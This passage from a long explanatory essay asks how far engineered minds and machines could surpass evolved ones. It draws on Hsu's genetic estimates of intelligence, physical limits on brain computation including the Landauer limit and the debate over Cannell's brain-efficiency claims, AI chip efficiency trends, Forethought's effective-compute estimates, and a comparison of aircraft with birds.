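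*Evolutionary and differential psychology* goes further and argues that higher ability has hardly any drawbacks, so mutation load matters much more than trade-offs. That is hard to reconcile with the guppies bred for larger brains, which had smaller guts and fewer young. More likely, trade-offs limit how good an undamaged human brain can be, and mutations leave every actual brain somewhat below that level. Manufacturers can test chips and discard the faulty ones, so machines can avoid much of this kind of loss. But removing a person's entire mutation load would produce only a very good example of the existing human design.

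### Hsu's estimate from many small genetic effects

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that the gene variants people already carry could combine to produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and estimated that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly. The noise in his method was larger than the signal, so he treats the estimate mainly as evidence that the number is not much higher than 10,000.

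Suppose that 10,000 variants have equal effects, and that the favourable version of each has a frequency of 50 per cent. Each person has two copies of every gene, so 20,000 relevant copies. The average person has 10,000 favourable copies, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71. Someone with all 20,000 would have 10,000 more than average, or about 141 standard deviations. Hsu's rougher calculation gives about 100. The chance of this happening naturally is 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Hsu guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was about six standard deviations above average. In this model, that would take only about 420 extra favourable copies out of a possible 10,000.

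The answer depends heavily on how common the favourable versions already are. If the unfavourable version of each of N variants has a frequency of p, a person with no unfavourable versions is √(2Np/(1 − p)) standard deviations above average. For 10,000 variants, this is 47 if p is 10 per cent and 14 if it is 1 per cent. Hsu's data suggest that the unfavourable versions are mostly the rarer ones, and he uses frequencies of 10 to 20 per cent, which give 47 to 71. These are standard deviations of the genetic contribution alone. If genes account for half the variation in test scores, the range is 33 to 50 standard deviations of the scores themselves.

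Even these smaller numbers are enormous, but breeders have moved some plant and animal traits similarly far outside their natural range. In an experiment on maize that has run for more than 100 generations, the lines bred for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. But oil content and egg number are much simpler than reasoning, which depends on many parts of the brain working together.

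Hsu's calculation also assumes that the effects of the variants add up, however many a person has. This is roughly true among existing people, and Hsu explains why it would be so even if genes interact strongly. If an unfavourable version has a frequency of 10 per cent, only one person in 100 has two copies, so any special effect of having both contributes little to the differences between people. Sexual reproduction also keeps breaking up combinations of genes that work well only together, so selection acts mainly on variants that help independently. The additive rule therefore describes people who differ from the average by a few hundred copies, but it has no such support for someone who differs by thousands.

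Even a very slight curve in the relationship would make the prediction badly wrong. Suppose someone whose number of favourable copies is z standard deviations above average gains z − z²/60 standard deviations in ability. At z = 2, the gain is only 0.07 less than under the additive rule, a difference that would be hard to detect. But the gain peaks at 15 standard deviations when z = 30 and falls to zero at z = 60.

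Height shows that the additive rule must eventually fail. Hsu estimates that height depends on about as many genetic variants as intelligence does. One standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres, so 141 of them would make a person about 10 metres taller, and no human skeleton or heart could support such a body. We understand bones and blood pressure well enough to see roughly where the rule must fail for height, but nobody understands the brain well enough to say where it fails for intelligence. Hsu's argument makes it plausible that people could be considerably more intelligent than anyone so far, but it doesn't establish by how much.

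### What standard deviations cannot measure

An IQ score describes a person's rank in a population. Test makers give the test to a large sample and convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Only about one person in a billion would be six standard deviations above average, so no sample contains enough people to define such a score. A score 141 standard deviations above average would have no meaning as a rank, because there would be nobody to compare with.

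A standard deviation is not a fixed amount of capability either. Suppose people can repeat seven digits on average after hearing them once, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A memory card that stores a billion digits is then hundreds of millions of standard deviations above average, yet it cannot reason. If people became more alike, the standard deviation would shrink, and the same card would score even higher without having improved.

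Test scores have also risen over time, a trend called the Flynn effect. Some rose by about two standard deviations over the past century, as much as Shulman predicts from doubling the brain. Hsu attributes the gains largely to better living conditions and schooling, since American adults in 1900 had averaged only about seven years of school. James Flynn stresses that some skills improved greatly while others hardly changed. Doubling the brain could therefore raise scores as much as a century of better schooling and living conditions did, but we have no reason to think the two would make people equally good at inventing a drug or proving a theorem.

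Greater ability still helps well above the average. Hsu describes a study that followed children who scored in the top 1 per cent at age 13 into middle age. Those who had scored in the top one in 10,000 were more likely than the rest to earn doctorates and patents. The study cannot show, however, whether each further standard deviation of ability adds as much as the one before.

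## Calculations from physics: how close the brain is to its limits

Heat, noise and the speed of signals limit both neurons and transistors, so we can use physics to study radically different brains and machines. Comparing people with one another reveals little about such brains or machines. If the brain already does as much computing per joule as physics allows, a machine can outdo it only by using more energy or by finding a method that needs less computing. If the brain falls far short of that limit, better hardware alone could bring large gains.

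### Trade-offs in brains made of neurons

Neurons send electrical pulses along fibres called axons. Thicker axons carry pulses faster but take up more room and use more energy. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its pulses only about 40 per cent faster. If the same rule holds over a wide range, pulses ten times as fast would need axons 100 times as wide, with 100 times the energy use and 10,000 times the cross-section.

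Smaller neurons could sit closer together, but small neurons misfire. A neuron's pulse depends on ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane that open to let electrically charged atoms through. Random heat motion can open a channel. A stiffer channel would resist this but would take more energy to open, so neurons have channels that open easily and fire only when many of them open together. Thin axons have room for too few channels to average out the errors. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that an axon becomes too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The brain's thinnest axons probably send about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

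Larger brains also need more and longer wiring. If every neuron were linked to the same share of the others regardless of brain size, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many links. In real brains, that share falls as the number of neurons grows. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, and white matter takes up a larger share of the volume. Larger brains also have more specialised areas, with few long connections between them. Biologists long saw this specialisation as a sign of intelligence, but the neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks it is mainly a way of coping with the wiring problem.

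Saving on long connections seems to have a drawback, since Martijn van den Heuvel found in 2009 that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate stops tend to have higher IQs. But if the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain thickened fast enough to keep up as brains grew larger, it would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

Primates partly escaped these trade-offs. Cortical neurons are hardly bigger in larger primate brains, so a primate brain with twice the mass has roughly twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent brain with twice the mass has only 60 per cent more. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. An apparent limit on brains may therefore apply to only one kind of brain. Laughlin himself doubts there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns.

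Machines have no ion channels, but very small transistors are unreliable too. In 2011 Scientific American warned that at about 10 nanometres, one stray atom of boron could make a transistor behave unpredictably. Chipmakers have since changed the shape of transistors and continued to pack more of them onto each chip.

### Elephants and whales

An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms, more than three times as much as ours. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) gives neuron counts that show why we can't compare the intelligence of elephants and people by brain size alone.

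| Species | Neurons in the neocortex | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 20 billion | about 80 billion |
| Elephant | about 6 billion | about 250 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 37 billion | unknown |

Elephants have three times as many neurons as people but less than a third as many in the neocortex. Most of their other neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Elephants therefore can't show what would happen if the human neocortex grew.

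Pilot whales are a better test, since they have nearly twice as many neocortical neurons as humans, and nobody has found that they reason better. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth thinks intelligence depends on both the number of cortical neurons and how fast they communicate. Whales and elephants have widely spaced neurons, so their signals take longer to arrive. This would fit the view that increasing brain size brings diminishing returns.

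But whales also lack hands, and researchers have few ways to test how well a pilot whale reasons. Cannell attributes much of human success to language, which lets people pass their discoveries on to later generations. If he is right, a whale might have considerable ability and still achieve little. The whale counts are good evidence that a large neocortex is not enough for human achievements, but they don't rule out that a larger one would help people.

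### The Landauer limit

Wiring and misfiring limit brains because of the materials brains are made from. The Landauer limit is the least energy that any kind of computer, whatever it is made from, must release as heat when it erases one bit of information.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids total entropy to fall. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Its entropy is k·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. It then has only one possible state, and its entropy is zero. The surroundings must gain at least the k·ln 2 that the cell lost, and at temperature T this requires heat of at least

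kT·ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Rolf Landauer published the argument for this limit in 1961. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports that physicists first measured the heat more than 50 years later, using a tiny bead that flipped between two laser traps.

Computers can in principle avoid using this energy by taking reversible steps. These steps can run backwards, so they erase nothing and the Landauer limit does not apply to them. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, a review of the theory, describes how Charles Bennett began studying algorithms with more reversible steps in 1973. No one has yet built a large, practical reversible computer.

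Ordinary computers use far more energy than kT·ln 2 because they have to be reliable. An energy barrier keeps a stored 0 from turning into a 1, but random heat motion sometimes carries the bit over the barrier. If the barrier has height E, the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT). Physicists usually give such small energies in electronvolts (1 eV = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules).

| Energy per bit | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Chance of an error at body temperature |
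|---|---|---|
| 0.0185 electronvolts | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 electronvolts | 5.4 | about 1 in 42 |
| 1 electronvolt | 54 | about 1 in 18 million billion |

Even at 1 electronvolt, a modern chip with five billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, would make nearly 300 errors every second.

A conventional chip loses all of this energy each time it erases a bit, but physics does not require that. *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (DaemonicSigil, 2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a method that loses less. The machine first lowers the barrier between the two states, then slowly raises the energy of the unwanted one, so that the particle storing the bit has time to leave before its energy rises much. This can be highly reliable while using little more than kT·ln 2. Mike Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, commented that such methods usually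 take longer and that the equipment controlling them also needs energy. Fast and reliable computing therefore needs more energy than the Landauer limit, but how much more depends on the design.

### Cannell's calculation

Jacob Cannell compares the brain with the best conventional computer that could do the same work at the same size. By "conventional" he means a computer that erases bits as it goes and sends signals along ordinary wires. He does not claim that the brain is close to the Landauer limit itself. He assumes that the brain uses 10 watts, half the usual estimate.

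He starts with the wiring. The brain contains about a billion metres of axons and dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He treats each fibre as a chain of segments a nanometre long, and assumes that each needs about 1 electronvolt, or roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, to pass on a bit reliably. At an average of ten bits a second, the wiring needs

10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

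With less reliable signals, 0.1 watts might be enough.

Next he considers the synapses. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ of them, and each is active about once every two seconds. Each activation is comparable to one to ten multiplications, because the synapse scales the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. This gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A synapse represents quantities by the number of charged particles that flow through it. If the number is N, it varies randomly by about √N, so the synapse can represent only about √N distinct levels. Eight-bit precision requires 256 levels, and therefore about 65,000 (256²) particles. Each particle takes 0.1 electronvolts, so one operation needs about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and all the synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt.

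Wiring and synapses thus need at most about 2 watts, and Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of its energy limit for its size. But his lower figures for the two parts add up to 0.2 watts, which would put a brain that uses 20 watts a hundred times above the minimum.

The figure for synapses also depends heavily on their precision.

| Precision | Particles needed | Least power for all synapses |
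|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 0.1 to 1 watt |
| 6 bits | 4,096 | 0.007 to 0.07 watts |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 0.002 to 0.02 watts |

Measurements in the hippocampus suggest that synapses have an average precision of about 5 bits. Cannell correctly replies that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. But if a tenth of synapses have 8-bit precision and the rest have 5-bit, the total for synapses is only 0.01 to 0.1 watts. Most of the minimum then comes from the wiring, so the conclusion depends on his estimate for wires.

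He also estimates that a computer with the brain's abilities could be 10 to 100 times narrower, but argues that it would overheat. A brain a tenth as wide would have to lose the same heat through a hundredth of the surface. If it could cool only by radiating, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to glow.

### The objections and the prize contest

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was impressed by Cannell's work, announced a prize for checking it. The debate drew more than a hundred detailed comments, and the estimate for wires received some of the sharpest criticism.

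Moving information has no minimum energy. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that chips send signals along their wires at a much higher voltage than the wires need. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use that voltage on their wires too, but a signal on a wire would stand out clearly from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so chips lose about (500/0.7)², or 500,000, times as much energy in their wires as they need to.

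To save this energy, engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters on each chip, or a new kind of switch that works at very low voltage. Byrnes knows of laboratory demonstrations but doesn't expect commercial chips soon. In a short wire, the voltage rises everywhere almost at once, so he also rejects the model of a wire as a chain of segments that each use energy to copy a bit to the next.

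According to one contest entry, a real 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing about 0.9 watts, or 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Cannell had given about 10 femtojoules for wires with complex error correction.

Cannell replied that he regretted calling his figure "fundamental". He had meant it for very thin wires packed closely together. Thicker cables save energy, but they take up space that a brain or chip cannot spare. He also noted that insulated axons and the copper wires on chips lose similar amounts of energy, though evolution and engineers arrived at them separately. He takes this as evidence of a real trade-off between space and energy, while Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence. Byrnes's explanation of losses in chips is more convincing because it relies on standard electronics, but his alternative remains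 unproven in manufacturing. Cannell's figure isn't a physical limit, though it may be a fair guide to the wires that engineers can make cheaply today.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the brain could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit, because its signaling is so redundant. About 10,000 molecules cross a synapse to pass on one pulse, thousands of ions flow through the membrane, and the cells then have to pump them all back. Cannell answered that the particles are needed for precision, and that a synapse also stores the strength of the connection and adjusts it as the brain learns.

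That explains why a synapse that works by counting particles needs so many, but it doesn't show that a computer must work that way. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use as little as about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Cannell considers the lower figure unrealistic because a digital multiplier needs about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 short pieces of wire.

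Another problem is that Cannell counts the operations a brain performs, not those that thinking requires. A contributor to the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* compared this with a container of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas is doing that many useful calculations. The brain could run its own circuits very efficiently even if much simpler circuits would reason just as well. This is the most important objection for the argument from evolutionary constraints, because it leaves room for better designs even if all Cannell's physics is right.

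His argument about heat is weaker still. A litre-sized sphere has a surface of about 0.05 square metres, five times what he assumes, and the brain is cooled by blood rather than by radiating heat. About 750 millilitres of blood pass through it each minute, enough to carry away 20 watts while warming by half a degree. Machines can be cooled much faster. A commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts. Cannell accepted that moving heat to a larger surface helps, but thought that in people it gains perhaps a factor of ten.

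Two physicists had already given related opinions in interviews with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. David Wolpert expects the way an axon carries a bit to be very far from the theoretical limit, though he notes that cells build proteins very efficiently (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). Cannell could agree with both, because he compares the brain only with conventional computers. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts uses 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer limit for each operation.

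The contest's four prizes of $150 went to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman on the subject, chose them for bringing new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. But in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) he says he became much more sceptical of Cannell's view and now thinks the model of wires is probably invalid. He still finds many of Cannell's points about hardware trade-offs sensible.

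### Paying for speed

Even if Cannell is right, machines could be much faster than brains. Wires carry signals more than a million times faster than axons do, but animals could not make full use of such wires because every operation takes energy. If the energy per operation is already close to its minimum, running the same circuit a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the power.

The table starts from Cannell's figure of 10 watts and assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

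| Speed compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per calendar year | Electricity per year of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 watts | $9 | $9 |
| 1,000 | 10 kilowatts | $8,800 | $9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 megawatts | $8.8 million | $9 |

An animal whose brain used 10 kilowatts would have to eat as much as a hundred people, while a data centre can supply that much power to a single rack of computers. Scarce food therefore limited the brain's speed, a constraint that machines don't face. Running faster also doesn't increase the energy a machine uses for each thought.

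Cannell uses the same reasoning to explain why brains are slow. With 10 watts of power, a designer can build either a slow machine with about 100 trillion bytes of memory or one that runs at a billion steps a second but has only about 100 million bytes. An animal has a lifetime of experience to store, so the large, slow memory is more useful.

The table describes hardware that nobody has built. In a brain, each synapse both stores the strength of a connection and does the calculation. A GPU has to fetch the strengths from separate memory chips a few centimetres away. For a network the size of a brain, Cannell estimates that fetching them all once would take 3,000 joules, so a hundred steps a second would need 300 kilowatts. Engineers reduce the energy needed per input by using each strength for many inputs before fetching the next. About 1,000 GPUs from 2021 could hold such a network and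 run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, using about a kilowatt per copy, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times faster. On existing hardware, it is therefore easier to use extra computing power to run more copies than to make one copy think faster.

Electricity would not be a serious obstacle to running a few such systems. Byrnes points out that if an AI needed a thousand times the brain's power to do comparable work, its electricity would still cost much less than the minimum wage. An AI using 20 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $2 an hour to power. Cannell replies that energy matters more when there are many systems. If each used 20 kilowatts, the world's entire electricity output of less than 5 terawatts could run fewer than 250 million of them. Whether the brain counts as efficient therefore depends on whether we measure thinking per joule, per dollar or per hour.

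Speed might also make better methods possible. The brain can take only about a hundred steps in a row during a quick task, and Cannell takes this as a sign that it wastes few of them. A commenter on his post replied that the limit may also rule out some good algorithms. A computer that has only two steps to find the sine of an angle must look it up in an enormous table, but with 200 steps it can calculate the sine using almost no memory. Some kinds of reasoning might likewise become simpler if a machine could run thousands of steps in quick succession. Nobody knows whether such methods exist for most thinking.

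### The efficiency of newer chips

Cannell used GPUs from 2021, which performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 300 watts, or 0.3 trillion per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 trillion per joule at 16-bit precision for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip of the Hopper generation. The H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision. According to calculations by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in gu-log's blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), operations per joule at 8-bit precision rose by 47 per cent from Hopper to the next generation, Blackwell, and by 83 per cent from Blackwell to its successor, Rubin.

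| Hardware | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|
| GPU of 2021, in Cannell's round figures | 0.3 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.8 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | about 4.1 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | about 7.5 |
| Brain at 20 watts, in Cannell's count of synaptic operations | 5 to 50 |

Chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so Rubin is still slightly below the lower estimate for the brain. Chips have nearly caught up on this measure, but it leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data, where brains have their greatest advantage. It also doesn't measure how much thinking a brain or a chip does with each operation.

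Better use of existing circuits can matter more than raw efficiency. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports that Blackwell systems deliver up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as Hopper systems when running the AI model DeepSeek-R1. Raw 8-bit efficiency rose by only 47 per cent between the two generations. NVIDIA attributes the difference to faster memory, faster links between chips and 4-bit numbers. The 50-fold figure is a manufacturer's best case, but it fits Cannell's view that moving data is a large part of the problem.

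Performance per dollar has improved too. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* reports that the GB300 chip delivers about 200 times the performance of NVIDIA's 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price. For a buyer with plenty of electricity, this gain may matter more than operations per joule.

Estimates of how much more efficient chips can become differ enormously, mainly because they assume different minimum energies for an 8-bit multiplication. The table compares them with a current level of about 10 trillion operations per joule, the round figure in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025).

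| Assumption | Operations per joule | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Digital multiplier with 100,000 pieces of wire at 1 electronvolt each (Cannell) | 6 × 10¹³ | 6-fold |
| Analogue multiplier at 10⁻¹⁵ joules (Cannell) | 10¹⁵ | 100-fold |
| Best version of current chip technology (Epoch AI) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 200-fold |
| Ten bit erasures at the Landauer limit (Forethought) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million-fold |

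If efficiency keeps rising by 40 per cent a year, the 200-fold improvement will take about 16 years. The last row is a physical limit for computers that erase bits, and nobody has a design that comes near it. The limit leaves out the energy used by wires, and it would be hard to reach at high speed because the methods of erasing a bit are slow. An estimate that chips could become a few hundred times more efficient is much better supported than an estimate of a million times.

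### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also estimates how much progress could come from software and from making more chips. It measures all of this as "effective compute", meaning the computing needed to get the same results without the improvements. The work is a rough research note, and Forethought says it is less confident than usual in its methods.

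| Source of progress | Possible increase | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹²-fold | Training could become more efficient than human learning |
| Chip technology | 10⁶-fold | The Landauer limit |
| Number of chips, using energy on Earth | 10⁵-fold | AI could use 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold |

Multiplied together, these give a 10²³-fold increase. Capturing all the energy of the sun would add another factor of a billion.

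The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Forethought estimated that a person's brain performs 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the AI would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Closing that gap accounts for the first five of the twelve factors of ten, and would only make machines as efficient at learning as people.

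The other seven, the midpoint of a range from four to ten, are for how far machines could surpass human learning. Forethought argues that an AI could have better data and spend all its time studying, and that the brain's algorithms are probably far from the best, because brains had to meet biological constraints and evolution is a blind search. That part of the estimate assumes what the argument from evolutionary constraints is supposed to show, so it can't also be evidence for that argument.

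Effective compute does not measure intelligence either. A 10²³-fold increase is about 76 doublings. In the simple model in the first section, each doubling adds the same benefit, so 76 doublings add 53a, nearly eight times the original benefit of 6.9a. The same increase could add far less if returns diminish faster than in that model, or if a task has little room for improvement.

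## Aircraft compared with flying animals

Engineers have been building aircraft for more than a century, so we can compare their designs with those that evolved. AI Impacts compared aircraft with flying animals to help predict how AI might compare with biological minds. Aircraft are much faster and heavier than any bird, but whether they are more efficient depends on how we measure efficiency.

### The cost of transport

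The usual measure is the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight moved and unit of distance travelled. Tucker (1973), in *Bird Metabolism During Flight*, expresses it as

cost of transport = P / (W × V)

where P is the food or fuel energy used each second, W is the weight in newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams) and V is the speed. The units cancel, which leaves a plain number. A cost of 1 means that travelling one metre takes as much energy as lifting the traveller's own weight by one metre.

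Tucker found from measurements of flying animals that the least energy an animal can use, per unit of weight and distance, is about 0.896 × W^(−0.227), where W is its weight in newtons. This gives 1.1 for a 35-gram budgerigar, 0.69 for a 322-gram gull and 0.33 for a bird of 8.5 kilograms, about the weight of a wandering albatross. Larger flyers therefore use less energy per kilogram to travel the same distance. Tucker warned that the measurements were scattered and came from only a few species, which might not be typical.

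### Lift, drag and engines

In steady level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is how many newtons of weight the wings support for each newton of drag. It is also how many metres a flyer can glide forwards in still air for each metre it sinks.

The thrust is therefore W divided by L/D. Since energy is force times distance, this is also the mechanical energy needed per metre. Muscles and engines turn only a fraction η (eta) of the energy in food or fuel into useful work, so the flyer actually uses W / (η × L/D) per metre. Dividing by the weight gives

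cost of transport = 1 / (η × L/D)

*Flight energetics of barn swallows across speeds* reports that swallows have high aerodynamic efficiency but convert energy poorly. They used 10.9 watts per newton of body weight in flight, compared with 6.3 for a thrush nightingale.

Life Itself's *Planes II*, an online copy of a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, explains why flyers of very different sizes can have similar lift-to-drag ratios. A flyer stays up by pushing air downwards. At low speed it meets less air each second and has to push it down harder, which takes more energy. At high speed, ordinary air resistance dominates. The total drag is roughly

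½·c·ρ·A·V² + W² / (2·ρ·V²·S)

where c is the drag coefficient (a measure of how streamlined the body is), ρ is the density of the air, A is the frontal area and S is the square of the wingspan. The first term rises with speed and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and L/D is then √(S/(c·A)). This depends on the flyer's shape but not on its size or on the density of the air.

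The model predicts a best speed of 540 miles per hour for a Boeing 747 and 32 for an albatross. The 747 actually cruises at about 560 miles per hour and the albatross at about 30 to 55. However, the model underestimates drag, giving the 747 a lift-to-drag ratio of 28 when the real figure is about 18.

### An albatross and a Boeing 747

*Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost* (Sachs, Traugott and colleagues, 2012) gives the wandering albatross a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and calculates that an 8.5-kilogram bird needs 81 watts of mechanical power to fly at 70 kilometres an hour. If its muscles are 20 per cent efficient, the value Tucker used, it uses food energy at a rate of 405 watts. Its cost of transport when flapping in still air is then 1/(0.2 × 20), or 0.25, compared with 0.33 from Tucker's formula.

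Jet engines are about one-third efficient, so a 747 uses 1/(⅓ × 18), or 0.17, joules to move each newton of its weight one metre. By this calculation, it uses a third less energy than the albatross for the same weight and distance. The result is sensitive to the figure assumed for muscle efficiency, and at 30 per cent the two would use the same amount.

Size does not explain the airliner's lead over the albatross in any simple way. If Tucker's formula held for something as heavy as a 747, the cost of transport would be only 0.03. At a lift-to-drag ratio of 18, the aircraft would then need an engine that delivered almost twice the energy in its fuel, which is impossible.

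Albatrosses rarely flap their wings in flight. Sachs and colleagues attached satellite trackers to 20 of them and found that they fly in a repeated curve lasting about 15 seconds, within roughly 15 metres of the sea. The bird climbs into the wind, turns at the top, descends with the wind behind it and turns again just above the water. The wind is much stronger at the top than at the bottom, so the bird gains more energy in the upper turn than it loses in the lower one, and the surplus is enough to make up for drag. Its elbows lock, so it can hold its wings out with no muscular effort. *Flight Modes in Migrating European Bee-Eaters* cites a measurement showing that a wandering albatross, while soaring, used energy at only 2.4 times its basal rate, the minimum that keeps a resting animal alive.

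AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines and did not count energy taken from the wind. In Tucker's units, its estimates are 0.03 to 0.07 for the albatross and 0.12 to 0.26 for the 747, which makes the bird about two to eight times better. This way of counting is useful for comparing fuel costs, because wind is free. It is a poorer measure of how well muscles and wings work, since much of the energy that moves the bird never passes through its muscles. Older estimates for animals have the opposite fault. According to Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *An updated estimation of cost of transport for flying species*, they largely ignored the help that fliers get from moving air.

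### How the ranking changes with the yardstick

AI Impacts also calculated how far each flyer travels on a fixed amount of energy, regardless of its weight. On one kilojoule, a monarch butterfly travels about 350 kilometres, an albatross 240 metres and a 747 about 2 millimetres. The best machine on this measure was a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol, travelling 32 metres per kilojoule. After accounting for weight, however, the 747 is about three times as efficient as the butterfly.

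Range gives a much closer contest. The energy in the fuel, divided by the energy used per metre, gives a range of roughly

η × L/D × (share of the weight that is fuel) × (energy per kilogram of fuel / g)

where g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 newtons per kilogram. The last factor is about 4,000 kilometres for both body fat and jet fuel, which are chemically similar. Nothing else in the formula depends on size, so a bird that is nearly half fat should fly about as far as an airliner that is nearly half fuel. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Art of approximation* (2008) gives 11,570 kilometres for the longest known non-stop flight by an animal, a bar-tailed godwit that flew from Alaska to New Zealand, and 13,450 for the maximum range of a 747-400. An aircraft built only for distance, the GlobalFlyer, covered 41,467 kilometres. Fuel made up 83 per cent of its take-off weight, and it had help from high-altitude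 winds.

| Yardstick | Flying animal | Aircraft | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | albatross, 70 km/h | 747, 900 km/h | aircraft |
| Longest non-stop flight | godwit, 11,570 km | GlobalFlyer, 41,467 km | aircraft |
| Cost of transport without wind | albatross, 0.25 | 747, 0.17 | aircraft |
| Cost of transport when wind is free | albatross, 0.03 to 0.07 | 747, 0.12 to 0.26 | animal |
| Distance on one kilojoule | monarch butterfly, 350 km | model aircraft, 32 m | animal |

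Aircraft can carry far more than flying animals. Cargo makes up about one-third of the weight of a full 747 freighter, or 120 tonnes, which is the weight of 14,000 albatrosses. But if only the cargo counts as useful weight, the 747's cost of transport triples from 0.17 to 0.5.

Birds adjust to their surroundings better than aircraft do. Harvey, de Croon and colleagues report in *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* that most birds can switch between stable and unstable flight by bending the elbow and wrist. A stable flyer returns to its course after a gust, while an unstable one can turn more sharply. Engineers have built small drones with wings that change shape, but these remain difficult to control in both states. Hawks can also swoop up to a perch and stall just before they reach it, so they need no runway. Some aircraft can take off vertically, and drones with several rotors can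 inspect the inside of nuclear buildings, but no single aircraft combines these abilities with an albatross's range.

An albatross also finds its own fuel, catching prey on foraging trips that can cover 15,200 kilometres. Its body replaces worn feathers and heals minor injuries. A 747 depends on refineries, airports and mechanics. The cost of transport excludes the energy needed to run these, as well as the food an albatross ate while growing up.

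### Better designs and larger budgets

A machine can outperform an animal because it has a better design, which achieves more with the same resources, or because it has a larger budget of energy, materials or money. Rearranging the formula for the cost of transport separates the two for speed:

V = (P/W) × η × L/D

| Factor | Flapping albatross | 747 | Effect on the 747's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
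| Food or fuel power per newton of weight | 4.9 watts | 42 watts | × 8.6 |
| Efficiency of muscles or engines | 0.2 | 0.33 | × 1.7 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 20 | 18 | × 0.9 |
| Speed | 19 metres per second | 250 metres per second | × 13 |

Most of the 747's thirteenfold advantage in speed comes from burning far more fuel for its weight. Its engines are more efficient than muscles, but its shape is slightly less aerodynamic than the albatross's, partly because engineers designed it for speed and payload. The best sailplanes, which give up both, glide more than 50 metres for each metre they sink.

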